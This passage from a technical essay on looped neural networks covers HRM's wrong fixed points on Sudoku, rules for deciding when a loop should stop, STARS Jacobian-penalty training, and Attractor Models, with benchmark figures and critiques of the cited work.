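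In HRM we can see how a loop ends up in the wrong place. Averaged over many Sudoku puzzles, its error falls smoothly with each pass, which makes it look as if the network gradually improves its answer. Ren and Liu found that single puzzles behave quite differently. The error usually drops a little, stays flat for many passes, and then either falls to zero almost at once or never does. They distinguish four kinds of run:

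- The state reaches the solution within a few passes.
- It lingers near a wrong answer, then jumps to the solution.
- It wanders or oscillates without settling.
- It settles on a wrong answer.

For one puzzle of the second kind, Ren and Liu started the network from many states in a plane containing both the wrong resting place and the correct one. A clear boundary divided the plane into two regions. The network reached the solution in one or two passes if it started on the correct side, but otherwise it went to the wrong answer and stayed there for a varying number of passes, sometimes forever. In this plane, the state always moved towards the closer resting place.

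A wrong resting place that the state later leaves can't strictly be an attractor, though Ren and Liu use the term for both right and wrong resting places. HRM is deterministic and its input stays constant, so a state close enough to an attracting fixed point can never leave. In runs that escape, the wrong resting place must be something weaker, such as a slow point or a saddle. This makes prediction harder, because we might mistake a long pause there for the end of the run.

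It is less clear why the state stops at a wrong grid. Ren and Liu counted the repeated digits in every row, column and box of the decoded grid. The count was low at the wrong grid where the state stopped, rose slightly on the way to the correct grid, and then fell to zero. The wrong grid therefore has fewer repeated digits than the grids around it. Ren and Liu do not claim that HRM minimises this count.

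HRM always starts from the same state, so the outcome depends on the puzzle and how it is written down. Swapping digits throughout a puzzle, such as every 3 with every 7, leaves its logic unchanged but gives the network a different input, and possibly a different boundary. Voting over nine such versions raised accuracy from 55.0 to 73.2 per cent. Also voting over ten checkpoints from the same training run, and including some easier puzzles in training, raised it to 96.9 per cent.

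Ren and Liu added the easier, partly solved puzzles to the training data to fix another failure. HRM had been trained only on very hard puzzles. When only one row or even one cell was missing, it often found the solution and then changed it, and it kept a correct answer only about 75 per cent of the time. The problem disappeared after the easier puzzles were added. HRM could therefore have a fixed point at the solution of hard puzzles without having one at the solution of easy puzzles.

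### When should a loop stop?

Someone running a loop has to decide when to stop without knowing the right answer. The simplest rule is to stop when the latest step, Δ(k) = h(k+1) − h(k), is shorter than some threshold. Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, propose using the change between steps instead:

|Δ(k) − Δ(k−1)| < threshold, twice in a row

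This quantity depends on direction as well as length. For two steps of equal length, it ranges from zero when they point the same way to twice that length when they point in opposite directions. The table compares the rules on four simple kinds of motion, with a threshold of 0.1.

| How the state moves | Length of a step | Change between steps | What the rules do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves its distance to a fixed point each time | shrinks to 0 | shrinks to 0 | Both stop, correctly |
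| Drifts by 0.05 per iteration in one direction | 0.05 | 0 | Both stop too early |
| Drifts by 1 per iteration in one direction | 1 | 0 | Only the change rule stops, wrongly |
| Flips between 0.1 and −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Neither stops |

Damping in FPRM addresses the flipping state, where the answer may already be correct. Both rules would also stop at one of HRM's wrong fixed points, because the state does not change there. Even among models that settle, the length of the last step does not show how good the answer is. Movahedi and colleagues compared two versions of FPRM that differed in normalisation but had similar step lengths at each stage. One kept improving for almost twice as long as the other and became more accurate.

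Pappone and colleagues tested their rule on a 12-layer language model about the size of GPT-2, with three separate loops. Raising the threshold from 0.00001 to 0.01 cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds and left prediction quality almost unchanged. With the step-length rule, quality began to fall above 0.001 and was much worse at 0.01. Huginn's rule of stopping when the next-token probabilities barely change kept the quality but was slower, because it has to decode the state over the whole vocabulary at every iteration. It could also stop too early on an HRM run that pauses at one wrong answer before jumping to another.

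Their explanation for the difference is not entirely convincing. They argue that the state follows a spiral, so its steps can stay the same length while their direction keeps changing, and that the change between steps becomes small once this turning is steady. But if the steps have equal length and each turns by 60 degrees, the change between them is as long as the steps themselves. The turns they measured in later checkpoints were about 50 to 60 degrees, so the change should be nearly as long as the steps. Part of the advantage may come from having to pass the test twice, which makes the rule stricter at the same threshold. Comparing the rules at equal running time would settle this.

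### Training a loop to stay stable

Researchers can also train the loop so that extra iterations do less harm, rather than look for a better time to stop. Yang and colleagues first studied why this is difficult, using a one-layer transformer that learned four-digit addition with four iterations. When the layer normalised only the inputs to its attention and MLP steps, the model stayed accurate for a few extra iterations, but its state kept growing and its accuracy eventually collapsed. When the layer also normalised the state, the state stayed bounded but soon settled where the model's answers were wrong. Penalising the distance between successive states made little difference to either version.

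Their method, STARS, changes training in two ways. It draws a random number of iterations for each batch, and it adds a penalty on the Jacobian J at the last state reached:

loss = 0.9 × task error + 0.1 × |Jv|²

To get v, they multiply a random vector by J once and rescale it to length one. Many repetitions would turn v towards the slowest-decaying or fastest-growing mode, and |Jv| would then approach the spectral radius in simple cases. One repetition takes little compute but is inexact. For the earlier two-feature example of transient growth, with matrix rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5), starting from (0, 1) gives an estimate of about 1.0, although the spectral radius is 0.5. This may not be a drawback, since the penalty then also discourages some transient growth. The penalty applies at states the loop passes through, not at a fixed point, so a low value does not prove that the loop will settle.

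On addition, the STARS model reached a fixed point and stayed at 100 per cent accuracy however many iterations it ran. Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned Ouro-1.4B on 400,000 mathematics problems, with and without STARS. The table gives the average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | 2 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 64.5% | 67.4% | 55.1% |
| With ordinary fine-tuning | 65.3% | 70.5% | 53.0% |
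| With STARS | 66.9% | 74.2% | 65.6% |

STARS roughly halved the drop in accuracy between four and eight loops compared with ordinary fine-tuning. On GSM8K alone, accuracy fell from 82.0 to 74.5 per cent with STARS and from 80.1 to 60.1 per cent without it. Even with STARS, eight loops were slightly less accurate than two.

The STARS model's fine-tuning also included eight loops. It drew between 1 and 16 loops, and the distribution that Yang and colleagues used puts roughly one batch in six at eight or more. The comparison therefore shows that a model can learn to tolerate more loops when its training includes them. It is weaker evidence that a stable Jacobian keeps a language model working beyond its training range, although Yang and colleagues' separate tests suggest that the penalty and the random loop counts each slowed the decline.

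*Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) introduces *Attractor Models*, which have no fixed number of loops. An ordinary transformer produces an initial output, and a numerical solver then searches for a nearby fixed point of a smaller repeated block. The solver stops when applying the block again would change the state by only a small fraction, or when it reaches a maximum number of steps. During training, the initial output moves closer to the fixed point, until removing the solver reduces accuracy only slightly.

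A model with 27 million parameters reportedly solved 91.4 per cent of hard Sudoku puzzles, but Movahedi and colleagues got only 71.4 per cent when they tried to reproduce the result. The stopping test measures only how close the state is to settling, so a wrong grid would pass as easily as a correct one.
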